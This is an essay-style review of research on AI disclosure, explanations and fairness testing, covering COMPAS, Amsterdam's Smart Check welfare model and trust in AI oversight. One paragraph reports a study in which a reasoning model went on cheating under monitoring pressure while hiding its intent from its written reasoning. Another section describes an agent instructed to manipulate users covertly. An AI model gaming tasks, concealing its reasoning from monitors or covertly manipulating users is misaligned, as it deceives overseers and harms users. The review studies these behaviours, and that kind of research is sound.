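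Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, varied how much detail articles gave about their use of AI. They recruited 40 people and excluded six who had overlooked or not read a disclosure. Everyone first read four articles without any disclosure. In two later sessions, one group saw a single line about AI use, while the other saw a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, said that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Questionnaire scores fell significantly only with the detailed version and only for lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15. Scores for political articles hardly changed. The share of sessions after which people would have subscribed fell from 50% to 28% with the detailed version, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These falls are hard to regard as corrections of misplaced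 trust, because the paragraph gave two reasons for confidence that the single line lacked.

The same readers checked sources more often when articles had a disclosure. They could spend a token to see the source behind an article, and did so for 31% of articles without a disclosure, 42% with the single line and 46% with the paragraph. This seems like good calibration, because checking the source of AI-written news is better than believing or dismissing it outright. In interviews, however, more people gave interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking. The session without disclosure also always came first, so part of the increase may come from readers getting used to the tokens. When Prajod and colleagues asked which disclosure people preferred, 22 of the 34 chose the detailed one, which is a consistent preference even if the added information makes them trust a newspaper less.

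### Explaining how a system works

An early experiment suggested that explaining an algorithm can raise trust in it, but that adding more detail can lower trust again. *How Much Information?* (René Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students in an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for biased or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only their adjusted grade, some also read an explanation of the adjustment, and some saw both the explanation and the original grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Showing them the original grades as well lowered their trust again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups.

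Kizilcec concluded that designers who want trust should offer neither too little information nor too much. This is reasonable advice for gaining trust, but the experiment did not compare a fair algorithm with an unfair one, so it cannot show whether the explanation made students' trust more accurate. A disappointed student who reads a calm description of bias correction might feel reassured even if the correction is bad. The original marks gave her a way to check that description. If her peers had all marked her generously and the algorithm had cut her grade, she had a reason to ask questions, and it would be odd to call the marks "too much information" for prompting them.

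Survey evidence is mixed on whether people with a general understanding of AI trust it more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) cites a Danish project in which people who understood AI approached its output more critically. It also cites an international survey in which AI literacy, training and confidence in using AI had a modest positive association with trust, while confidence in the way companies and governments manage AI had a much stronger one. Neither finding shows whether knowledgeable people trust the right systems. A person could become more critical of one use of AI and more confident in another, and her average trust score would not show either change.

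Knowing about the general flaws of AI does not always help people resist a particular piece of AI-generated misinformation. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of cutting taxes for companies and the rich. Before reading it, some participants read a passage explaining that AI systems are trained on biased human text and cannot distinguish accurate from inaccurate information when they generate an answer. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article when they later reasoned about the economy.

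The fall in general trust was a correction, since the passage described real weaknesses. But the passage didn't tell readers which claims in the article were wrong. In the second of the two experiments (1,223 participants in total), a rebuttal of the article's content reduced its influence, and the rebuttal and the passage together eliminated it. Researchers who measured only attitudes to AI would have judged the passage a success, although on its own it did little to reduce the article's influence.

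### Explaining why a system gave an output

An applicant rejected by a bank usually wants to know what counted against her. The bank's explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually determined the result, and plausible if it sounds like a good reason. An explanation can have one quality without the other, especially when the bank uses a complicated program to decide and a second, simpler one to generate the explanation. The simpler program may predict nearly all of the first one's decisions while relying on different factors. In a segregated city, for instance, it may predict them well from postcodes even if the first program uses race.

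For *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a program for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, then produced explanations that closely matched its decisions. One explanation mentioned race and gender. Others left out race and gender and cited acceptable factors that correlated with them. Participants with a background in law and criminal justice were nearly ten times as likely to trust the program when the explanation hid its use of race and gender.

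The program was the same throughout, so the extra trust was undeserved. The participants looked for the right fault and would have rejected the program if they had found it. This kind of scrutiny fails when an explanation matches the program's decisions but misstates its reasons, and checking how often the two agree on decisions won't reveal the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, so we can't infer how often ordinary explanations do so by accident. But a company that knows its program uses a forbidden factor has a motive to prefer an explanation that hides it.

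Even an honest explanation can raise trust indiscriminately. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were, and showed some of them explanations for its recommendations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendations, right or wrong, and the joint decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. An explanation that helped people calibrate their trust would have led them to accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

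### Disclosing faults and hidden interests

Published bias tests and developers' incident reports give specific evidence of faults. A disclaimer takes much less effort and gives only a general warning that the system may be wrong. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence because some people take them as signs of honesty. He showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI and collected 378 responses. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5.

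These figures don't establish the argument. Todkar reports trust by subject and by the presence of persuasive language, but doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer. He does compare how strongly people said the disclaimer had influenced them, and its placement made no significant difference. Each person rated about ten texts, some with a disclaimer and some without. On average, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 for texts without one, and between 3.23 and 3.40 for the three kinds of text that had one. Since people reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, their answers are a poor measure of influence. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore a few written comments, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

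The idea is still plausible, but if it is right, the added trust is mostly undeserved, because a company can print the same sentence under every answer without knowing how accurate the answer is. In the larger experiment by Spearing and colleagues, ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes had no significant effect on trust in AI or on reliance on the misleading article. One would expect this of a warning that applies equally to good and bad answers.

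Specific warnings can do much more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI agent for advice. The researchers had instructed the agent to push each person towards a harmful goal without revealing it, such as making risky decisions when the person had asked about managing money. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the agent's third reply that the agent could be manipulative. DISARM then labelled replies that used tactics such as flattery, and participants could open a label to see the relevant phrase and the hidden incentive behind it.

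On a 100-point scale of belief, participants without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's position, and those with them moved 3.3. Agreement that the agent had good intentions averaged 5.02 out of 7 without the warnings and 3.51 with them. Ratings of its ethics fell by a similar amount in statistical terms, while ratings of its capability fell less. Participants did have more reason to doubt the agent's aims than its skill, because it was reasonably capable and was using its abilities against them.

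Because every agent in this experiment was manipulative, the fall in trust was appropriate, and the people who kept their trust were mistaken. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the warnings help people tell a manipulative agent from an honest one. The labels were also unusually reliable, since the researchers had the agent record each tactic before using it. When they had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human judges. A product that relied on labels produced this way would probably flag honest agents as manipulative too, and people might learn to distrust those agents or to ignore the warnings.

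After the researchers told everyone what the agent had been doing, both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. One agent that researchers had programmed to deceive is weak evidence about the aims of other assistants, but better evidence that such deception can go unnoticed. People who had not realised this had a reason to become somewhat more careful.

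### O'Neill and Nguyen on the people who must disclose

Having to disclose information also changes how people behave. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this central to her criticism of transparency in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that deception damages trust, while secrecy need not. Transparency ends secrecy but not deception, and can even encourage people to deceive. When they know that everything they write will become public, employers write bland references and officials leave awkward facts out of their reports. The public then has less reason to believe the additional documents it receives. O'Neill also complained that organisations release masses of information that outsiders can't sort or check, which does little to help them decide whom to trust.

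The penalty for disclosing AI use gives people a motive for this kind of evasion. A professor who expects to lose his students' trust by being honest may say nothing, or may describe the AI's part as proofreading. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty can encourage concealment and falls on those who comply with disclosure rules. They suggest that organisations that require disclosure should enforce the rule firmly, so that honest people are not the only ones penalised.

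Training an AI system can similarly make its written reasoning more presentable but less useful to anyone deciding whether to trust it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI worked with a model that wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and penalised it during training when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on a task. When they applied strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but its written reasoning no longer showed it.

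C. Thi Nguyen, also a philosopher, takes O'Neill's argument further in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). In O'Neill's account, officials keep acting for their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks experts may also change what they do. They often have good reasons that only people with their training can follow, and if they must justify every decision to outsiders, they will tend to make decisions that outsiders can understand. Suppose a loan officer has learned over twenty years that one bad harvest is weak evidence of whether a farmer will repay. If the bank publishes its criteria and every decision must fit them, she may stop using what she knows and make worse decisions. Nguyen makes a parallel argument about communities whose members share an understanding they can't easily explain to strangers.

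Nguyen concedes that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, and that people who simply defer to experts are vulnerable to both. He sees no neat way to resolve the conflict between transparency and expertise. In lending and benefits, though, there is a strong case for accepting some loss of expertise. The officer may mistake prejudice against certain farmers for insight into farming, and a rejected farmer has an interest in finding out whether that happened. The farmer also needs the reason in order to contest the decision, whether or not the explanation makes anyone trust the bank.

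O'Neill's argument also allows a good deal of openness. She favoured "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and expertise examine the work and report on it in terms others can assess. An inspector could check the officer's loans against the farmers' repayment records without making her reduce each judgment to published criteria. The farmer would have to trust the inspector, but would no longer depend entirely on the bank's own account.

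Both arguments apply to the people who choose and design a scoring program, but not directly to the finished program. It has no reputation to protect, and it calculates the same score whether or not anyone publishes how it works. A bank that must justify each factor in public may settle for a cruder program, which is the loss Nguyen fears. It may also drop a factor it was ashamed to defend, which would benefit the public.

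### Which falls in trust are corrections

The best test would be to make the same kind of disclosure about good and bad systems and see whether trust falls only where it should. Few of these experiments did this, so we have to judge by what participants learned. Those who lost trust in a bail program because it used race, or in an agent because it was working against them, had learned something that made it untrustworthy for their purposes, so the disclosure corrected misplaced trust. The same is true when people lose trust in someone whom others expose for hiding AI use, provided that this person owed people the truth about it.

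The loss of trust from simply admitting to AI use is mostly a side effect, because the admission isn't evidence of bad work or a lack of care. Dismissals and grading are partial exceptions, since employees and students can reasonably expect some personal attention, but even then trust should depend on how much attention they got. A professor could avoid the loss of trust by hiding his use of the software, as long as nobody found out. His students' trust would then depend on their not knowing how he graded them, so it would fail Baier's test of a sound relationship.

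## How fairness testing can supply reasons for distrust

Telling students that a professor graded with AI gives them little evidence of how well he graded. A fairness test usually gives more direct evidence of whether people should trust a system. It can support distrust by finding bias, or by showing that the system meets one accepted standard of fairness but violates another. People may also have reason to distrust a system that does well, because the test may not cover what they most object to.

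### Findings of bias

Gender Shades, a well-known 2018 fairness study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' programs for guessing people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A single figure for overall accuracy would have hidden most of this gap. A darker-skinned woman who read the study had good reason not to rely on the programs. She also had reason to distrust the companies if they should have tested for the gap before selling the programs, or if they did nothing once they knew about it.

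An organisation's response to a finding can therefore matter as much as the finding. In October 2026, Dutch journalists revealed an internal analysis of fines at the benefits agency UWV (Gore-Langton, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, 2026). According to the analysis, the agency's fraud unit had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV's board had received the analysis by the previous December. The social affairs minister asked for a thorough investigation. If the analysis is sound, claimants with such surnames have reason to distrust the fraud unit, whether software or staff picked the cases. If the board also did nothing about the analysis for ten months, those claimants have reason to doubt that the board would act on the next problem.

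### How one score can be both fair and unfair

COMPAS is a score that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that it was biased against Black defendants. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) describes the dispute. ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labelled "high risk". Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, and several academics answered that this was the wrong comparison. They argued that a score is fair if defendants with the same label are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race, and that COMPAS met this standard.

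Both sides had their numbers right. ProPublica was asking for error rate balance, under which people who don't reoffend run the same risk of a false alarm in every group, and people who do reoffend are equally likely to escape notice. Northpointe was asking for predictive parity, under which the same proportion of high-risk people in each group go on to reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why an imperfect score cannot satisfy both when one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof rests on one equation:

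FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols stand for these proportions within a group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score called low-risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score called high-risk.

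The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct high-risk label, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct high-risk labels gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

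Suppose the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the score calls high-risk | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders the score calls high-risk | 200 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
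| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

A judge using the score wants to know what a label means, and can reasonably call the score fair because a high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. A defendant subject to the score wants to know how likely it is to wrong her. If she is in group A and is not going to reoffend, she can reasonably call it unfair on the same results, because she is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a defendant in group B who is also not going to reoffend.

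Better engineering won't remove the conflict unless it produces a score that is never wrong. In the Broward County data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate without changing the PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. The alternative is to set different cut-offs for the two groups, so that the label means slightly different things for each. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best approach in some cases, but according to Green, American anti-discrimination law would generally forbid giving up predictive parity.

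The conflict alone doesn't justify distrusting a court that uses such a score. It follows from arithmetic, so even the most conscientious court would face it, and it isn't evidence that this one is careless about defendants. But it does justify demanding reasons, because somebody chose which kind of error to equalise, and that choice leaves innocent people in group A worse off. The court owes them an explanation, and a bad one can be evidence that it has too little regard for them.

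Northpointe called the gap in false alarms a natural result of unbiased scoring when groups "happen to have different distributions of scores" (quoted in Green, 2020, *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*). This explains what causes the gap, but not why Black defendants who won't reoffend should put up with it.

A better explanation would start with what happens to people labelled high-risk. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is an ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that the harm depends on how a court uses the score. If a high-risk label leads to jail or a longer sentence, a higher false positive rate means more undeserved punishment. If it leads to help with staying out of trouble, which is the purpose of some scores, a false positive may only give help to someone who didn't need it. A court therefore needs a much stronger justification for using the score to detain people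 than for using it to offer help.

A court that cites the arithmetic would also have to defend the data. These tests count someone as a reoffender if the authorities catch them, and Chouldechova cites federal figures in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a test that relies on that difference can mislead. Defendants' records also do not fully explain the gap in false alarms. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk score even after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. Defendants' distrust would be appropriate if the court had never looked into any of this and used the arithmetic as an excuse.

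### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing an algorithm called Smart Check in 2019. That year, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm in a childcare benefits system that falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the city wanted to show that it could use such software fairly. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

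When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that fewer people would be investigated but errors would be found in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

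Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so if investigators had wrongly suspected one group more often, it could learn to do the same.

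The city then had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided that the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged should be the same in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the journalists' methods, shows how much depended on this choice. The first version of the model gave these results:

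| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Fairness measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute, and here the conflict arose over real benefit claims. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation, but the city admitted that its staff's judgements about this were partly subjective.

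By the city's own measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers too. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not merited investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

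The correction widened two disparities that the city's measure did not capture. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and this difference increased. The city didn't know this because it had not checked for bias against parents. In the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch Algorithm Register, it told the public that on almost all sensitive characteristics the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did.

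The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved it. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the city had probably set the cut-off score too low. Raising it would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

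According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists published their code and data but had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. With so few applications, part of the difference between men and women could also be due to chance.

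According to both accounts, the deciding factor was that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, as Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, put it. He and some colleagues wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council accepted his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

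### The recipients who distrusted it from the start

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project, but it did not have the approval of the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and failed to persuade it in two more meetings. In March 2022 the council called for the city to stop the project. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

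This was two months before the city found, in May 2022, that the model was heavily biased against migrants and men, so that finding can't have caused the distrust. The council instead objected that treating someone's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the use of personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

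De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that its members were very scared of another scandal. They probably were, but that fear was reasonable after a series of scandals. Amsterdam itself had once used a fraud scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The council's objections also seem to have rested on more than emotion, since the city took some of its reasons seriously enough to drop age from the model and cut the number of other variables.

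What the council knew in 2022 therefore justified its distrust, whatever its members felt. The pilot's failure adds only limited support, because the council had warned of discrimination but nobody had predicted that a model biased against migrants and men would end up biased against women and Dutch nationals. The council's argument from the 3% figure was also weaker than it looked, because that figure counts only fraud, while Smart Check screened for all incorrect applications, including honest mistakes.

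De Koning may still be right that no test result would have changed the council's mind. It is unreasonable to reject good evidence that a model is unbiased, but someone can accept that evidence and still object that the city shouldn't use personal data to predict which poor people will make mistakes. Most of the council's case consisted of objections like this one.

Recipients lost this channel for their objections in January 2024, when the city abolished the Participation Council. According to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), it did so because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check. In it, the city promises to replace the council and, in the meantime, to consult organisations that represent recipients. Until the council is replaced, though, recipients who distrust the city's next algorithm have fewer ways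 to make the city explain it.

### Whether the measures failed in Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents Smart Check as having failed even though the city followed all the advice in the responsible-AI playbook. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, draws the stronger conclusion that it used all the recommended tools and still carried on with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he recommended that the city stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk.

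One could equally say that the measures worked. An early test caught a serious bias before the model affected anyone. The pilot then gave the city reason to doubt its correction of that bias, and an official cancelled the project before the model could screen every applicant in Amsterdam for years. The city had also given several versions of the model to journalists, who found a bias against parents that the city had missed. Few of the organisations behind earlier scandals had done anything similar. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

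The tests were better at finding faults than at showing that the model was fair. The good result after the correction covered only old applications, the groups the city had thought to check, and the one measure it had chosen. De Koning took it as permission to proceed: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." But it was much weaker evidence of fairness to new applicants than this suggests. Anyone who trusted Smart Check because of the register entry trusted it too much, even though the city sincerely believed what it wrote there.

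Finding a fault would also have achieved little if nobody had been willing to act on it. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticised him for it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member who learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, was among those asking questions. This is a modest example of what Krishnamurthy values in distrust, since officials who expected close scrutiny had a reason to stop when a result was inconclusive.

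Welfare checks were still unfair after the city cancelled the model, however. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described the cancellation as a decision to return to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on human bias in the checks, then postponed it several times. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the finding about caseworkers, because recipients had always said the existing system was discriminatory.

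Amsterdam's welfare recipients have some reason to trust the city's candour about algorithms, because it published more than most governments do and stopped using its algorithm when it could not rule out discrimination. They also have firmer grounds than before for distrusting its ordinary checks. A city that keeps putting off action on a known bias among its caseworkers can be accused of showing too little regard for the people affected, as can a bank that keeps using software it knows to be biased.

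### What a good result leaves out

Even if the pilot had gone well and Smart Check had passed every test the city ran, De Zwart would still have had a technical worry. A model can treat migrants and Dutch nationals alike on average, and men and women too, while being unfair to migrant women. A city can also test that group, but there are always smaller ones, such as migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and with few applicants in each it becomes hard to tell bias from chance.

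More testing doesn't resolve an objection to the practice itself. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026) that it wants public bodies to stop using them now, without waiting for the ban. De Zwart asks why Amsterdam doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied for it. Bias testing rests on the assumption that the city should be looking for wrongdoing among applicants.

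Green makes the most developed argument of this kind in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*. He distinguishes two reasons a score might label more Black defendants high-risk. The data may exaggerate how often they reoffend, for example because police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Or the data may be accurate, and Black defendants may reoffend more often because of segregation, underfunded schools and other results of past discrimination. Green argues that fairness tests focus on the first problem and mostly ignore the second.

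His central example is a score that predicts perfectly who will reoffend. Applied to the two groups above, it would label 500 people in group A and 200 in group B high-risk. The false positive rate would be zero in both groups, so the conflict between the standards would disappear, and the score would pass every fairness test based on error rates. But if a history of discrimination explains group A's higher reoffending rate, a court that jails everyone with a high-risk label will punish group A further for the effects of that discrimination.

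Green thinks such results are harmful as well as incomplete, because they lend authority to the institution that uses the score. If courts can present their decisions as objective, people may stop asking whether courts should jail defendants for crimes they have not yet committed. The US Supreme Court approved this kind of detention only in 1987, over the objection that it violated fundamental rights. Green observes that reformers now promote it as modern and smart because a score supports the decision. On this view, a favourable fairness test is dangerous because it raises trust in courts that don't deserve it.

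Green's argument depends partly on his politics. He judges reforms by how far they reduce imprisonment, and he draws on the movement to abolish prisons. Someone who thinks it right to detain dangerous defendants won't accept that the courts are unjust in the way he describes, and may see a fair and accurate score as an improvement. His claim about authority is also a prediction about what people will believe, which he supports mainly with historical parallels. One is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which Congress passed to make sentences more consistent. It moved power from judges to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and racial disparities increased. This shows that a procedure that looks fair can make matters worse, but not whether a good test result changes anyone's trust. In Amsterdam a good result persuaded the project's managers to go ahead, but the Participation Council had stopped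 engaging with the project by then, so the case doesn't show how such a result affects recipients' trust.

Defenders of scores reply that human decisions may be worse, and that nobody notices because nobody measures them. Chouldechova points to a large body of research in which statistical scores tend to be more accurate than professionals' judgement, and to studies of whether human decisions show racial bias. She warns against abandoning scores because of bad headlines. Discussing the Amsterdam case, Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than the caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. On this view, a published bias test can mislead people into distrusting the process that was tested while they go on trusting an untested one that may be worse.

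This is a good reason to compare a score with the decisions it would replace, but in many courts judges see the score and then decide for themselves. Green cites evidence that judges in Cook County, Illinois, departed from the score's recommendations 85% of the time and released far fewer defendants than it recommended. In two experiments, a score that suggested a higher risk influenced people more when the defendant was Black. The useful comparison is therefore between judges' decisions with and without the score, which a test of the score alone doesn't provide.

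Green also argues that courts have options beyond choosing between the score and the existing system. A court could respond to a high risk with support rather than jail, or detain fewer people before trial. It could also text defendants reminders of their court dates. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green applies the same idea more generally, recommending that governments reduce both the inequalities that lead to different scores and the harm a bad score does. If a wrong label did a defendant very little harm, she would have much less reason to care which group received more wrong labels.

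Defenders of scores are right that people should not trust human decisions merely because nobody has tested them. But a city can test its caseworkers without automating their work. Amsterdam learned of its caseworkers' bias only because it was building Smart Check, although the test required only records of whom the caseworkers had flagged and what the investigators found.

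## Whether audits, rules and incident reports earn trust

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could not have tested Smart Check themselves and depended on others to test it, publish the results and stop it if necessary. Most people affected by AI are in the same position, so their trust has to rest largely on accountability measures such as audits, enforceable rules and developers' reports of their own failures.

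### Trusting the institutions that police AI

Knowles and Richards start from a standard account of how trust forms, in which one person judges how able and well-intentioned another is, decides to accept the risk of depending on them, and acts on that decision. They argue that ordinary people can do none of this with AI. People subject to an AI system can seldom inspect it, don't know enough about the risks to decide whether to accept them, and often have no way to refuse.

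A patient doesn't examine her surgeon's qualifications, because she assumes that medical schools, licensing boards and courts keep out most of the bad surgeons. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust AI only in the same indirect way, by trusting the wider system that sets and enforces rules for AI.

To explain what people look for in such a system, they use the sociologist Anthony Giddens's three dimensions of an institution's structure. Signification is its shared language of symbols, such as a doctor's white coat. Legitimation is its norms, which people learn partly by seeing what the institution punishes. Domination is power over people and resources, including the power to make others comply. In the bank's case, an applicant would need a recognisable sign that the software had passed a proper check, a settled rule about what counts as unfair, and an official who could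 force the bank to withdraw the software. A weakness in one dimension also damages the others. For example, if nobody punishes banks for breaking the rule, people stop taking it seriously and the sign loses its meaning.

Giddens also thought that people learn to trust a faceless institution through the conduct of those who represent it. Sociologists call such conduct facework. Enforcement therefore has to be visible. A regulator who quietly persuaded the bank to repair its software would protect applicants without giving them any new reason for confidence. Knowles and Richards give these examples of conduct that builds or erodes trust:

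| Dimension | Builds trust | Erodes trust |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Stressing human control over AI; pointing to records that outside auditors examine | Grand promises about AI; explaining its inner workings to the public |
| Legitimation | Publicly removing harmful AI; displaying a certificate that was hard to get | Hiding untrustworthy AI; many companies each certifying themselves |
| Signification | Saying what "trustworthy" means in terms of the public's concerns | Giving purely technical reasons for trust; dwelling on inconsistent definitions of fairness |

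Knowles and Richards think that explaining an AI system to the public suggests to people that they must protect themselves. Instead, they would give the technical records to expert auditors, who would build up something like case law on which systems are acceptable. This may be right for the public at large, though it is a prediction from theory, not an experimental finding. A rejected applicant still needs to know what counted against her in order to contest it, and Knowles and Richards do want members of the public to be able to challenge AI in court.

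Their warning about definitions of fairness also shows that promoting trust can conflict with deserving it. A court that uses a risk score might keep more trust by not mentioning that it had to choose between two standards of fairness, but defendants would then trust it only because they didn't know about a choice that affects them.

Knowles and Richards conclude that the public has good reason not to trust AI until regulation provides real accountability. Weak enforcement takes away a reason to trust companies without giving a reason to distrust every one of them. A bank that nobody inspects might still treat its applicants well. Distrust of that bank is fitting only if it is liable to fail them, and showing this takes other evidence, such as a record of ignoring complaints. Distrust of the government is easier to defend, because the government owes people protection against harms they can't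 detect. If it lets companies use AI on them without any means of policing it, it is failing in that duty.

### What has changed since 2021

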